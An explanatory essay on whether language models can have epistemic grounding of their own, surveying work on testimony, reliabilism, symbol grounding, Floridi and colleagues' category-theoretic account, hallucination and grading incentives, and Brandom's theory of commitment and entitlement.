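# Whether Language Models Can Acquire Epistemic Grounding Independent of Human-Generated Content

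## What epistemic grounding is and how language models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing, most of it by people. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models and often answer factual questions correctly. Epistemic grounding is whatever supports a claim, so that holding it is more than guessing or repeating. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what grounding a model's answers have, and whether any of it can come from something other than what people have already written.

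The claim that Paris is the capital of France is correct whether it comes from a resident of the city, a reader in Peru who has just looked it up in an atlas, or a language model. What supports the claim in each case?

The resident's knowledge that Paris is the capital of France is not much better grounded than the atlas reader's. The resident has walked past the National Assembly and the presidential palace, but learned from school, newspapers and other people that the people inside govern France and that this makes Paris the capital. *The Epistemology of Testimony* (Lipton, 1998) makes the same point about a more personal fact, arguing that people can know their own birthdays only with the help of others.

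In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) describe a model processing millions of passages where "Paris", "capital" and "France" appear near one another, and adjusting its numerical settings until it predicts such passages well. They conclude that the model learns that people say Paris is the capital, which is different from learning that it is. But their list of ways a person learns the fact includes maps, other people's documents and conversation, as well as visits to government buildings. Most of these are also ways of learning what people say. So if someone who reads an atlas knows something that the model does not, relying on other people's words can't by itself explain the difference.

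### Knowledge, warrant and testimony

Philosophers who study knowledge mostly agree that knowing takes more than being right. *Epistemology* (Steup and Neta 2005) gives the example of Hal, a hypochondriac who is convinced that he has a fatal illness and happens to have one. Hal's belief is true only by luck. He lacks warrant, the support that separates knowledge from a belief, or a program's output, that merely happens to be true. *Reliabilism* (Plantinga 1993) defines warrant as whatever makes a true belief knowledge when there is enough of it, perhaps with an added condition for freak cases. This definition deliberately leaves open what warrant consists of. Philosophers long assumed that it was justification, roughly having good reasons, until Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a justified belief can still be true by luck. Suppose a driver in a district full of fake barn fronts happens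 to look at the one real barn. The driver's belief that there is a barn over there is true and reasonable, but most epistemologists deny that it is knowledge.

Steup and Neta list perception, introspection, memory, reason and testimony as the sources of knowledge. The resident knows the buildings through perception. Reason allows a person to infer something new from what they already accept, as when the atlas reader concludes that the French president probably works in Paris. Testimony is learning that something is true from what someone else says or writes, including in books, broadcasts and blogs, so the atlas counts as testimony.

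In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Nick Leonard sets out the two main views of what justifies a reader in believing a source such as an atlas. Reductionists say the reader needs positive reasons for thinking the source reliable, and those reasons cannot themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists say the reader is entitled to believe what people say unless there is reason for doubt. Small children are the standard problem for reductionists, because they plainly learn from their parents but have checked almost nothing for themselves. A model trained on text alone would be in a worse position than the children, since any evidence it could cite for the atlas's reliability would be more text.

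An older dispute about what warrant requires of a knower underlies this question. Internalists about knowledge hold that a knower needs good reasons that they can identify by reflection. Their best-known case is Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against having this power. One day he finds himself believing, correctly, that the president is in New York. Laurence BonJour, who introduced the case in 1980, concludes that Norman's belief is unjustified. Clayton Littlejohn discusses the case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*. Other cases suggest that knowledge doesn't require such reasons. Professional chicken-sexers accurately sort male chicks from female ones without any idea how they do it, and some philosophers say that they know which is which.

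Reliabilists count the chicken-sexers' beliefs as justified because a reliable process is enough, whether or not the believer can say anything about it. David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. The standard version of reliabilism is Alvin Goldman's, from 1979, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) lays out its two rules. A belief is justified if it comes from a process that yields mostly true beliefs, where "mostly" is vague but means well over half. A belief that comes from inference is justified only if its premises are justified and the inference is of a kind that reliably turns true premises into true conclusions. The chain of premises therefore has to start with some process that takes no beliefs as input, and perception is the obvious candidate.

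A language model could plausibly pass the first of Goldman's rules on Paris, but its reliability depends on what one counts. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and then give Hamburg when the sentence is turned round. The rule about premises is harder to pass. If the training text serves as the premises, the model is only as reliable as the people who wrote it, and the chain of premises starts with what those people saw and heard.

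An internalist will ask for reasons, and a model can give them when asked, but they may not be the reasons that produced its answer. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report evidence that the logical validity of a model's written reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer is correct. To that extent, the model resembles Norman, except that it can also compose explanations afterwards.

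A 2024 survey by Fierro and colleagues showed how much the answer to whether language models have knowledge depends on how knowledge is defined. The 105 respondents, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists, considered five definitions. The most popular was belief that comes from intellectual virtue, meaning roughly that the believer aims at the truth and reaches it because of that aim; 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with it. Plain true belief divided the two groups, with 52% of the computer scientists in favour and 49% of the philosophers against. Asked whether language models currently know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while the computer scientists split almost evenly, 31% to 34%. Asked whether models could know in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said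 yes. These figures are dated, since the respondents were judging the models of 2024.

The same paper includes a small demonstration that has held up better, using Llama-3-8B, a small openly available model. The model affirmed four claims, as many people would: platypuses are mammals, they have fur, they lay eggs, and mammals do not lay eggs. On a strict true-belief definition, which requires the believer to hold nothing that conflicts with the belief, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. On the justified-true-belief definition it does, because it produced a sound step-by-step explanation.

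### Grounding of meaning and grounding of warrant

Much of the literature on grounding in language models is about referential grounding rather than epistemic grounding. Referential grounding is the relation by which a word or an internal state is about a particular thing in the world. The classic puzzle is Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem of 1990. Someone who tries to learn what words mean from a dictionary alone goes from symbols to more symbols and never reaches the things they refer to. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

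Understanding a claim is different from having warrant for it. A person can understand the sentence "the number of grains of sand on this beach is even" and have no support for it. Armstrong's thermometer, by contrast, is reliable about the temperature but means nothing by its reading. Warrant still depends on meaning, because if "Paris" in a model's output refers to nothing, there is no claim to support. A sceptic who shows that the output is meaningless has therefore also shown that it lacks warrant, but an optimist who shows that it is meaningful must still argue separately that it is warranted.

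Floridi and colleagues distinguish three senses of grounding:

- **Perceptual** grounding is contact with the world through the senses and bodily movement. The person who writes that snow is white has usually seen some.
- **Causal-informational** grounding is a reliable channel that carries information from the world to a representation of it.
- **Normative-social** grounding is taking part in a community's practice of giving and asking for reasons, an idea they draw from the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom.

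They were writing about meaning, but the senses of grounding also apply fairly well to warrant. A reliabilist cares about the causal-informational kind. The normative-social kind resembles the internalist's demand for reasons, except that the demand comes from other people. A speaker who says that Paris is the capital has to defend the claim if challenged. The resident had a slight advantage in perceptual grounding.

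Floridi and colleagues, who also built a formal model of knowledge borrowed from human text, deny that language models have grounding of their own in any of these senses. Their denial of causal-informational grounding is the easiest to contest, because text also carries information, though noisily, from Paris to the model through the people who wrote about the city. Millière and Buckner think this indirect link arguably exists already.

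### What people supply at each stage of training

Whether human writing is the only channel depends on how developers build the models, which they do in stages.

The first is pretraining. The model is a neural network, layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes a probability for every possible next token given the ones before it:

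P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

An algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this over a collection of text, often trillions of words long, from websites, books, articles and program code. Millière and Buckner describe the resulting model as good at continuing text plausibly but unreliable at following instructions. People supply almost all of the training material, including its concepts and mistakes. They also supply the correct answer for every prediction, which is whatever the author wrote next. If most authors had written that Lyon was the capital of France, pretraining would have rewarded "Lyon".

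Developers then train the model further on selected, human-supplied examples of requests and good replies, which teach it to hold a conversation. Next they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank the model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. How much the model learns about the world from these rankings depends on how the raters judge. A rater who looks up the capital of France before ranking two answers passes on a fact, but if raters go by how confident an answer sounds, the model learns to favour confident-sounding answers.

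The most advanced models go through a later stage of training that teaches them to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. An important method in this stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a verifier such as a proof checker or a set of software tests automatically checks which ones succeed, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. People usually supply the problems and write the verifier. Sometimes they supply an answer key too, but with a proof checker nobody has to know the solution beforehand. Floridi and colleagues describe training material as coming entirely from human-made content. That fits pretraining but describes this stage poorly, because the model produces the attempts and a program checks them, though they could fairly reply that people wrote the program.

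After training, developers can connect the model to tools and sensors, such as a search engine, a database, a camera or a robot's arm. Floridi and colleagues class everything the model receives this way as more content, and they count even a photograph as a representation that people made with a device. This is clearly right for search results, which are mostly people's writing. It fits a temperature reading from a weather station less well, because people designed and calibrated the station but nobody stated the temperature.

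### Dependence of origin, of evidence and of standard

So far, "it comes from people" has referred to several different relations, so the discussion below gives each one a name. These are working terms and do not come from the literature.

Dependence of origin means relying on people for concepts and abilities. A model that solves a new equation with algebra it learned from textbooks depends on the textbook writers in this way. Dependence of evidence means relying on people for the evidence that supports a particular claim, as the atlas reader relies on the mapmakers for claims about Paris. Dependence of standard means relying on people for the rule that decides what is correct. When raters choose the friendlier of two replies, their judgement is the standard, so there is no further fact for them to get wrong.

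It is possible to have some of these without the others. An astronomer who learned optics from teachers and then spots an unknown comet needed their teaching to make the observation, but the evidence for the comet comes from the telescope. The weather-station reading is similar if an instrument's output counts as evidence in its own right, which Floridi and colleagues would dispute.

The claim that Paris is the capital of France, by contrast, depends on other people for its origin, evidence and standard, no matter who holds it. Even a resident of Paris learned the word "capital" from other people and got most of the evidence from them. The standard is also human, because a city is a capital only if people treat it as one. The claim therefore shows how much ordinary knowledge depends on others, but it is a poor test of whether a model could do without them. Independence of origin can't be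 the test either, because no educated adult would pass it. Independence of evidence is a better test, because people do sometimes achieve it.

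## The view that models only borrow what people have already established

Some philosophers and scientists think that a language model never has evidence of its own for anything it outputs. On this view, people observed, checked and wrote down the results, and the model rearranges what they wrote. Its answers may be correct and useful, but all the support for them comes from people. The oldest argument for this view is about meaning, because output without meaning makes no claim that evidence could support.

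### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean something to the computer itself, and not only to the people who read them. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language would find this hard but perhaps not hopeless, since scholars have deciphered ancient scripts using their own language and their knowledge of the world. An infant with only the dictionary could not even begin. Harnad thought that a program working purely with symbols is in the infant's position.

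His proposed solution is bottom-up. A system first needs sensory images, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina, and then must learn which features of those images separate horses from mules and donkeys. The word "horse" then names whatever has those features. With enough such names, the system can learn other words from descriptions. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence what a zebra is.

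*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was writing about symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and that he expected the problem to have a solution. He suggested using neural networks to learn the features. Language models are neural networks, and Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, argues that they escape the problem because it grew out of the theory that the mind is a kind of computer and affects ordinary language only if one also accepts questionable theories of meaning. But the network Harnad had in mind would receive images of horses. A network that receives only the word "horse", surrounded by other words, lacks the input from which he expected it to learn.

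Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, applies the problem directly to language models. He distinguishes direct grounding, which people get by seeing and handling things and finding out what happens, from indirect grounding, which they get from definitions and descriptions. Harnad and his co-workers treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define, and looked for the smallest set of words from which all the others could be learned through definitions. They found that about 1,000 words are enough. Many different sets work, all within a core that makes up roughly a tenth of the dictionary. Somebody who had learned the words in one of these sets from experience could therefore, in principle, learn the rest of the language by reading.

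A person can therefore learn almost all of their vocabulary from text, but only after learning the first thousand words or so from experience. A model trained only on text has not learned any words that way. Harnad concludes that it lacks both direct and indirect grounding, because a definition helps only a reader who already understands the words in it. The model can still teach people, as a dictionary can, because only the reader has to understand the explanation.

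This explains why an ungrounded model is useful to its readers. It doesn't explain how the model can compose sensible answers to questions that nobody has asked before, which Harnad calls a puzzle. He offers some hunches about regularities that appear in language at very large scale. But if those regularities are rich enough to produce sensible answers, they may also be rich enough to fix what some words refer to, and then grounding would not have to start from the senses. Harnad says this is impossible, but the dictionary study doesn't settle the question, because a dictionary gives each word only a definition or two, while a model's training text may use a common word in millions of sentences.

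### Two routes from a question to an answer

Floridi and colleagues accept Harnad's diagnosis and try to make it precise. They compare two ways a person, whom they call Alice, can get from a question to a claim about the world. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects and the arrows between them. In their version, an arrow can lead from one thing to several, because a text can have more than one reasonable reading.

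On the human route, Alice starts in a situation h, which includes her question and what she already knows. She consults something that people have written and interprets it:

H → C → Pred(W)

H is the set of such situations, C is the written content, and W is the set of possible worlds, or ways things could be. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true, and Pred(W) contains all propositions. At the end of this route, Alice has a list of propositions, P_human(h).

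On the model's route, she types a prompt instead:

H → C′ → G × C′ → O → Pred(W)

Software cuts the prompt into tokens (C′) and passes them to a trained model (G), which produces a string of text (O). Alice reads the string as one or more propositions, which gives her a second list, P_AI(h). Floridi and colleagues stress that Alice herself turns the string into propositions. For example, "Paris" is a string of five letters until somebody reads it as the claim that Paris is the capital of France.

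People also have an arrow for experience, x: H → W, that the model lacks. Alice can compare the sentence "snow is white" with snow, but they argue that a model can only compare it with other sentences.

The two lists allow a test. The model's answer is sound if everything on its list is also on the human list:

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Suppose Alice asks for the main inputs to photosynthesis, and the human list contains light, carbon dioxide (CO₂) and water. If the model answers "light and CO₂", it passes, because an answer may omit items. If it answers "light, CO₂ and soil", it fails, because soil is not on the human list. Floridi and colleagues define a hallucination as an item in the model's answer that is not on the human list. They also apply the test to a real case where an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. A chatbot that gave the airline's true policy and added the invented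 one would also fail.

A refusal to answer always passes, since an empty list is part of every list. Ambiguous prompts are harder to answer safely. Two people may type "What is the capital of Georgia?", one meaning the country and the other the American state. An answer is safe for both only if it is on both of their lists, and neither Tbilisi nor Atlanta is.

Floridi and colleagues therefore conclude that language models avoid Harnad's problem rather than solve it, by using content that people have already grounded. In a short commentary, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad agrees that models have no grounding but prefers to call what they do cheating, with a superhuman set of crib notes. He also argues that the experience arrow is not enough for grounding, because a system must be able to act on the things its words refer to and learn from its mistakes,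 as well as receive input from them. His version is easier to test, because one can observe whether a robot sorts mushrooms correctly but not whether it has experiences.

### What the soundness test can show

Floridi and colleagues call their test one of entailment, but it checks set inclusion, that is, whether each of the model's propositions appears on the human list. One proposition entails another if the second is true in every world where the first is. Suppose the model answers that photosynthesis needs at least two inputs. This follows from the human list of light, CO₂ and water but is not on it, so the test would count it as a hallucination.

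The obvious repair, adding everything that follows from the list, could let every answer pass, including soil. Floridi and colleagues allow the human list to contain contradictory readings, as any real library does, and in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. Logicians have ways to limit this problem, such as drawing conclusions only from consistent parts of the list, but the paper does not adopt one.

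A second difficulty is that the test compares the model's answer with a human benchmark rather than with the world. A model trained on the geology of 1900 would pass if it wrote that the continents had always been where they are now, because that was the textbook view. If it wrote that the continents move, it would be right, but the test would count its answer as a hallucination. In a similar case from the paper itself, a customer-service chatbot at the payments company Klarna correctly answered a programming question, which Floridi and colleagues class as a failure because the company's documents did not cover programming.

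Floridi and colleagues can reply that by "hallucination" they mean a claim without warrant, which may still happen to be true. If the geology model was only guessing, they are right to count its answer as a failure. But if it worked out the answer from the published descriptions of coastlines and fossils, its claim had support. Floridi and colleagues could then say that the claim belongs on the human list after all, since they define the list as what a suitably idealised person could draw from reliable content.

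That definition accommodates the discovery but makes the human list too broad. An idealised reader of the mathematics textbooks could deduce every theorem that follows from the axioms in them, whether or not anyone has proved it yet. A model that proved a new theorem would stay within the list, but so would a human mathematician, and if that counts as borrowing, mathematicians borrow too. The shorter list, of what people have already established, measures dependence of evidence, while the longer one measures little more than dependence of origin, which applies to everyone.

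Floridi and colleagues would presumably answer that the mathematicians have the experience arrow and the model does not. This difference is the basis of their view, but the test does not use it. By their own account, the arrow plays a mainly conceptual role. They draw it for people and leave it out for models, so they assume its absence rather than derive it from the diagram. Formally, the arrow leads from a person's state of uncertainty to the worlds compatible with that state, for example one where the snow is white and one where it is grey. This definition doesn't mention eyes or hands, and someone could draw a similar arrow from the internal state of a model. To rule this out, Floridi and colleagues need an argument from outside the mathematics. They argue that whatever reaches a model through cameras or other devices is only a representation.

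The arrow does appear in one small theorem about when a model's output counts as knowledge. The output counts if both routes single out the same possible world and Alice's experience has already singled out the actual one. But then Alice had no uncertainty left, so on this theorem she can rely on a model for knowledge only about matters she has already settled for herself.

The authors limit their analysis to a trained model answering a single question, with no conversation and no further learning, although they add that repeating ungrounded steps would not produce grounding. They admit that their human benchmark is idealised, but say that their arguments do not depend on it. Their argument about experience does not, but their account of hallucination depends on it completely. They also leave open whether a much richer connection between sensing and acting could one day amount to grounding.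 None of these objections weakens the main claim much when a model answers from memory about the capital of France, because people gathered the evidence and the model has it only through them. But this conclusion does not require category theory, and the mathematics does not extend it to claims that a model works out for itself.

### Seven fault lines between people and models

A different argument comes from comparing how people and models arrive at a judgement. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) divide human judgement into seven stages, match each to a stage in a language model, and find a "fault line" at every one.

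| Fault line | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Begin with what they perceive and with the people around them | Begin with text |
| Parsing | Take in a situation, with its objects, people and threats | Cut a string into tokens |
| Experience | Remember events and have an intuitive sense of objects and minds | Have statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Have feelings and goals | Have no aims of their own |
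| Causality | Reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise | Follow correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice their own uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Always have to produce an answer |
| Value | Have something to lose if they are wrong | Have nothing at stake |

Quattrociocchi and colleagues base the seven contrasts on a description of text generation as a random walk through a network of words, in which the probability of each step depends on the steps before it. Every continuation has some probability, but nothing in the walk marks it as true or false, and a larger model only estimates the probabilities better. The researchers coin the word "Epistemia" for the condition in which people accept plausible text in place of evaluation, and so feel that they know something without having judged it. This can happen even when the text is accurate, because the reader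 has still skipped the evaluation.

The random-walk description is less damaging than it sounds, because a mathematician's brain could also be described without mentioning truth, as cells that fire with some probability given the signals they receive. The important question is whether the whole process tends to reach true answers, and why.

Some of the contrasts are also out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models do no genuine reasoning, citing a drop in performance on unfamiliar causal problems, but models have since proved mathematical results that no person had proved. Others still hold. A model has no childhood memories and loses nothing by being wrong, and some philosophers think that someone with nothing at stake cannot really make a claim.

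In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) accept the warning about plausible text but reject the comparison behind it. They argue that Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person who has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions with a model that lacks the search tools, users and procedures that normally surround it. For example, Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that a person would hear the threat in "say that again and see what happens" from the speaker's voice, whereas a model reading a transcript may miss it, but a person reading the transcript couldn't hear the voice either.

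Cabitza and Colombo also think that the fault lines overstate how well people reason, since people often mistake correlation for cause and are often overconfident. Science is reliable largely because written records, replication and criticism catch individual mistakes. A telescope does not perceive anything and a database has no memories of its past, yet both contribute to knowledge when people use them properly. Cabitza and Colombo attribute warrant to the whole practice rather than to any one part of it.

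They give the example of two clinicians who use the same model. One asks it a question directly. The other uses it through a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, keeps them visibly separate from the model's summary, and shows where sources conflict. The system also requires the clinician to check and countersign every statement before it enters the patient's record. The second clinician's statements clearly have better support, although the model is the same. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call such safeguards partial remedies and warn that they can make a model more persuasive without making anyone more responsible. That warning does not apply here, because the clinician who signs is responsible.

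But the better support comes from the experts who wrote the guideline and the clinician who checked the statement. Cabitza and Colombo make a good case that a model can help produce knowledge. They don't claim that it has any grounding of its own, and their example fits the view that it borrows its grounding from people.

### Whether models only transmit what people have reasoned out

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, concedes more to models but still concludes that they borrow what people have established. Hila distinguishes reliable belief from reflective knowledge, which requires a grasp of why something is true. Someone who accepts on the word of trustworthy mathematicians that some infinities are larger than others has a reliable belief, but would need to follow the proof to have reflective knowledge. Most people have only reliable belief about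 most things, and Hila thinks this is fine as long as someone has the reflective knowledge. An engineer, for example, can rely on an equation because other people have checked it.

According to Hila, a model is always in the position of the person who trusts the mathematicians. Hila allows that it may be reliable, and even that it has something like "animal knowledge", the philosopher Ernest Sosa's term for beliefs that are reliable but unreflective. But it has no access to the reasons behind its answers. It also cannot check those answers against the facts, because people select its data and it cannot weigh evidence for itself. It therefore reliably passes on information that people have already reasoned out. Hila qualifies several of these claims with "at present" and "as yet".

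Even if Hila is right that models cannot reflect on their reasons, they may still do more than pass on what people have worked out. A pocket calculator does not understand arithmetic, but it can reliably multiply two long numbers that nobody has multiplied before. Hila agrees that models can find new patterns in data, but requires a person to explain a pattern before it counts as knowledge. This is an internalist requirement that a reliabilist would not impose.

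### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

If models only borrow what people have established, they should make errors where there is nothing to borrow, and several of these authors treat hallucination as evidence for their view. Floridi and colleagues argue that a model without grounding cannot tell a plausible sentence from a true one, so eliminating its hallucinations is impossible. Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and call ungrounded output a model's normal state. They consider a grounded answer a coincidence unless something outside the model constrains the output.

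Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by the computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A model that writes statements also assigns each one a probability, so it can be used to sort valid statements from invalid ones by accepting those above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues proved that, apart from corrections that are usually small, the rate at which a pretrained model writes invalid statements is at least twice its error rate in sorting an equal mixture of valid and invalid ones, so a model that cannot distinguish them will write invalid statements.

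Some facts follow no pattern, so even a very capable model can't infer them from other facts. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays, for example, doesn't help predict the next person's. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthday questions wrong. This is because the number of birthdays that appear once is a good guide to how many never appear.

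This argument applies whether or not the learner has senses. A person who had read the same documents and had to name a date for everybody would also make mistakes. The errors occur because the learner lacks evidence but must answer anyway, and developers can remove that requirement. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models. A system that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

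Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucination after further training largely on how developers grade models. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores best if it always guesses. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

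Hallucination rates measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in autumn 2026 differed widely between models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The comparison is rough because the models were not all running at the same effort setting.

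The rate is how often a model guessed instead of declining, counting only the questions it failed to answer correctly. It therefore differs from the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that gets 80 questions out of 100 right, gives wrong answers to 10 and declines 10 has a rate of 50%. A model that gets only 40 right, gives wrong answers to 6 and declines 54 has a rate of 10%. The second model's rate is a fifth of the first's, even though it made more than half as many mistakes and was much less useful.

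These figures refute the claim that models always have to produce an answer, because Gemini 4 Argon declined nearly all the questions it could not get right. The figures alone do not show that it could distinguish these from questions it could answer, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. Showing that would also require knowing how often it refused questions it could have answered.

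Lack of grounding is also a poor explanation of how often models guess. All four models learned mainly from human writing, and none has any grounding by the standards of Floridi and colleagues, yet the highest rate is nearly fifteen times the lowest. A more likely cause is that developers trained the models differently to handle uncertainty.

Because their test counts every refusal as a pass, Floridi and colleagues cannot say that all models must hallucinate. They could still say that any model willing to answer hard questions will sometimes get them wrong, and the figures are consistent with this, since even the lowest is above zero. But the same is true of people, so it is no reason to think that a model's mistakes come from a lack of grounding.

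## The view that knowledge requires answering for one's claims

People and language models both make mistakes, but people usually have to answer for theirs. A colleague who announces the wrong date for a meeting will be challenged, and will have to correct the date or explain where it came from. Some philosophers think that part of knowing something is being open to challenge for a claim and bound to defend, correct or withdraw it. If they are right, a language model might know nothing even if all its answers were correct.

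The objection that a model doesn't have to answer for its claims is different from the objection that its evidence is borrowed. A robot that took the temperature with its own thermometer would have evidence that nobody had written down, but it still wouldn't have to answer for the reading. A schoolchild who learned everything from one textbook has only borrowed evidence, but a teacher can ask the child to defend an answer.

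### Sellars's space of reasons

The idea goes back to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that when we call a state of mind knowledge, we place it in the logical space of reasons rather than describe it. This space is the practice "of justifying and being able to justify what one says". Similarly, someone could describe every banknote that passed between two people without mentioning that one owes the other money. A full description of a person's brain might include every cell that fires when they say "Paris", but not whether they have any right to say it.

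Sellars thought that even describing something depends on reasons. In a passage quoted in *If God Looked Into AIs* (Sambrotta, 2023), he says that words describe objects, "rather than merely label" them, only because they locate the objects in a space of implications. Armstrong's thermometer, which displays "30" on a hot day, only labels the temperature. A person who says that it is 30 °C outside has also ruled out frost and given other people a reason to leave their coats at home.

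### Commitment, entitlement and keeping score

Robert Brandom developed this view into a detailed theory of assertion. A speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment and becomes bound to defend it. The speaker may or may not also have an entitlement, the right to assert it. Brandom (2018) holds that understanding an utterance means knowing what the speaker has committed to, what would entitle them to it, and what is incompatible with it. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other.

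*Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) repeats some of Brandom's examples. Anyone who says that a figure is rectangular is also committed to its being polygonal. Entitlement can follow less strictly. Someone who sees a red sky in the morning, which is a warning according to the old sailors' rhyme, is entitled to say that a storm is probable, but may lose that entitlement if the barometer is rising.

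Brandom also uses incompatibility to define entailment. If I(p) is the set of claims incompatible with p, then:

p entails q if and only if I(q) ⊆ I(p)

Everything that rules out "polygonal", such as "circular", also rules out "rectangular", so "rectangular" entails "polygonal". The claim that the day will stay calm rules out a storm but not a red sunrise, so a red sunrise doesn't entail a storm. The definition doesn't mention eyes, hands or mental images, so it appeals to anyone who thinks a machine could learn meanings from text.

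Speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. Suppose two sailors, Ana and Ben, are on a quay at dawn, and Ana says that a storm is likely today. Ben now counts her as committed to that claim and to its consequences, for example that the small boat would be unsafe this afternoon. He asks why she thinks so, and she points to the red sky. Because she has given a reason, he counts her as entitled to the claim. He may now repeat it to others and refer them to Ana if they ask for reasons.

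Then Ben mentions that the barometer has been rising since midnight. The sky is still red, but that no longer entitles Ana to predict a storm unless she can answer this objection. She says that the needle sticks. Ben taps the glass, and the needle climbs a little further. Ana has no other defence, so she withdraws the claim. She can no longer give the storm as a reason for keeping the boat in harbour, although she is still committed to the sky being red. If she had insisted, Ben would have counted her as committed to the claim but not entitled to it, and he would probably have trusted her less the next morning.

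In Brandom's theory, saying that somebody knows something is also a way of keeping score of commitments and entitlements. If Ben says that Ana knows a storm is coming, he counts her as committed and entitled to the claim that it is, and he commits himself to the same claim. Attributing the commitment, attributing the entitlement and sharing the commitment take the place of belief, justification and truth, respectively.

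### The argument against models

Most of the philosophers who apply Brandom's theory to language models are writing about meaning or understanding. If Sellars's claim about knowledge is added as a first premise, their reasoning becomes an argument that models know nothing:

1. Knowing something requires a normative status: the knower must be committed to a claim and entitled to it.
2. Only someone who follows norms, and does not merely conform to a pattern, can have that status.
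3. Training, including training on human feedback, produces only conformity.
4. Models therefore lack the status, so they know nothing.

The distinction between following a rule and merely conforming to it comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher asks a pupil to keep adding two, and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, but then continues with 1004 and 1008. The numbers up to 1000 conform both to the rule "add two" and to the rule "add two up to 1000 and four after that", so the pupil's behaviour doesn't settle which rule applied. If the rule were whatever the pupil regularly does, 1004 could not be a mistake.

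Brandom calls the attempt to reduce rules to regular behaviour "regularism". The opposite error, "regulism", is to think that following a rule always means consulting a statement of it. Applying that statement correctly would require another rule, and so on without end. Brandom instead explains rules by how people treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect. The pupil's 1004 is a mistake because he belongs to a practice in which "add two" is binding.

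In *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, Sambrotta (2026) uses this as an objection to language models. He agrees with the original article that a model's answers could be indistinguishable from a competent speaker's and still only match the pattern of competent speech. Tinto (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Beyond Observable Performance*, using Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein to argue that performing well is not sufficient for competence in a language.

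Pretraining seems to produce only conformity, because it rewards a model for matching whatever the author wrote next. Human feedback looks more like correction, but Floridi and colleagues argue that the resemblance is superficial, because a model does not understand the reward as a reason, cannot reflect on whether to accept it, and bears no responsibility for its output. If a rater prefers "Paris" to "Lyon" after looking in an atlas, the atlas is the rater's reason, but only the preference affects the model, through an adjustment to its weights. The adjustment would be the same if the rater had clicked on the right answer by accident.

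Sambrotta contrasts how developers train language models with how children learn to talk. An adult who corrects a child treats the child as having made a claim and being answerable for it, whereas developers only calibrate a model to reproduce statistical regularities.

But a toddler who hears "no, that's a cow" doesn't reflect on whether to accept the correction either. Sellars thought that children begin by conforming to patterns that adults train into them, and only later learn to reason about the rules. So conformity at the start of training doesn't prove that a model is still only conforming at the end. A model receives rewards in training, but once it is in use, it also receives reasons. If a user writes that the barometer is rising, the model may drop its forecast and explain why.

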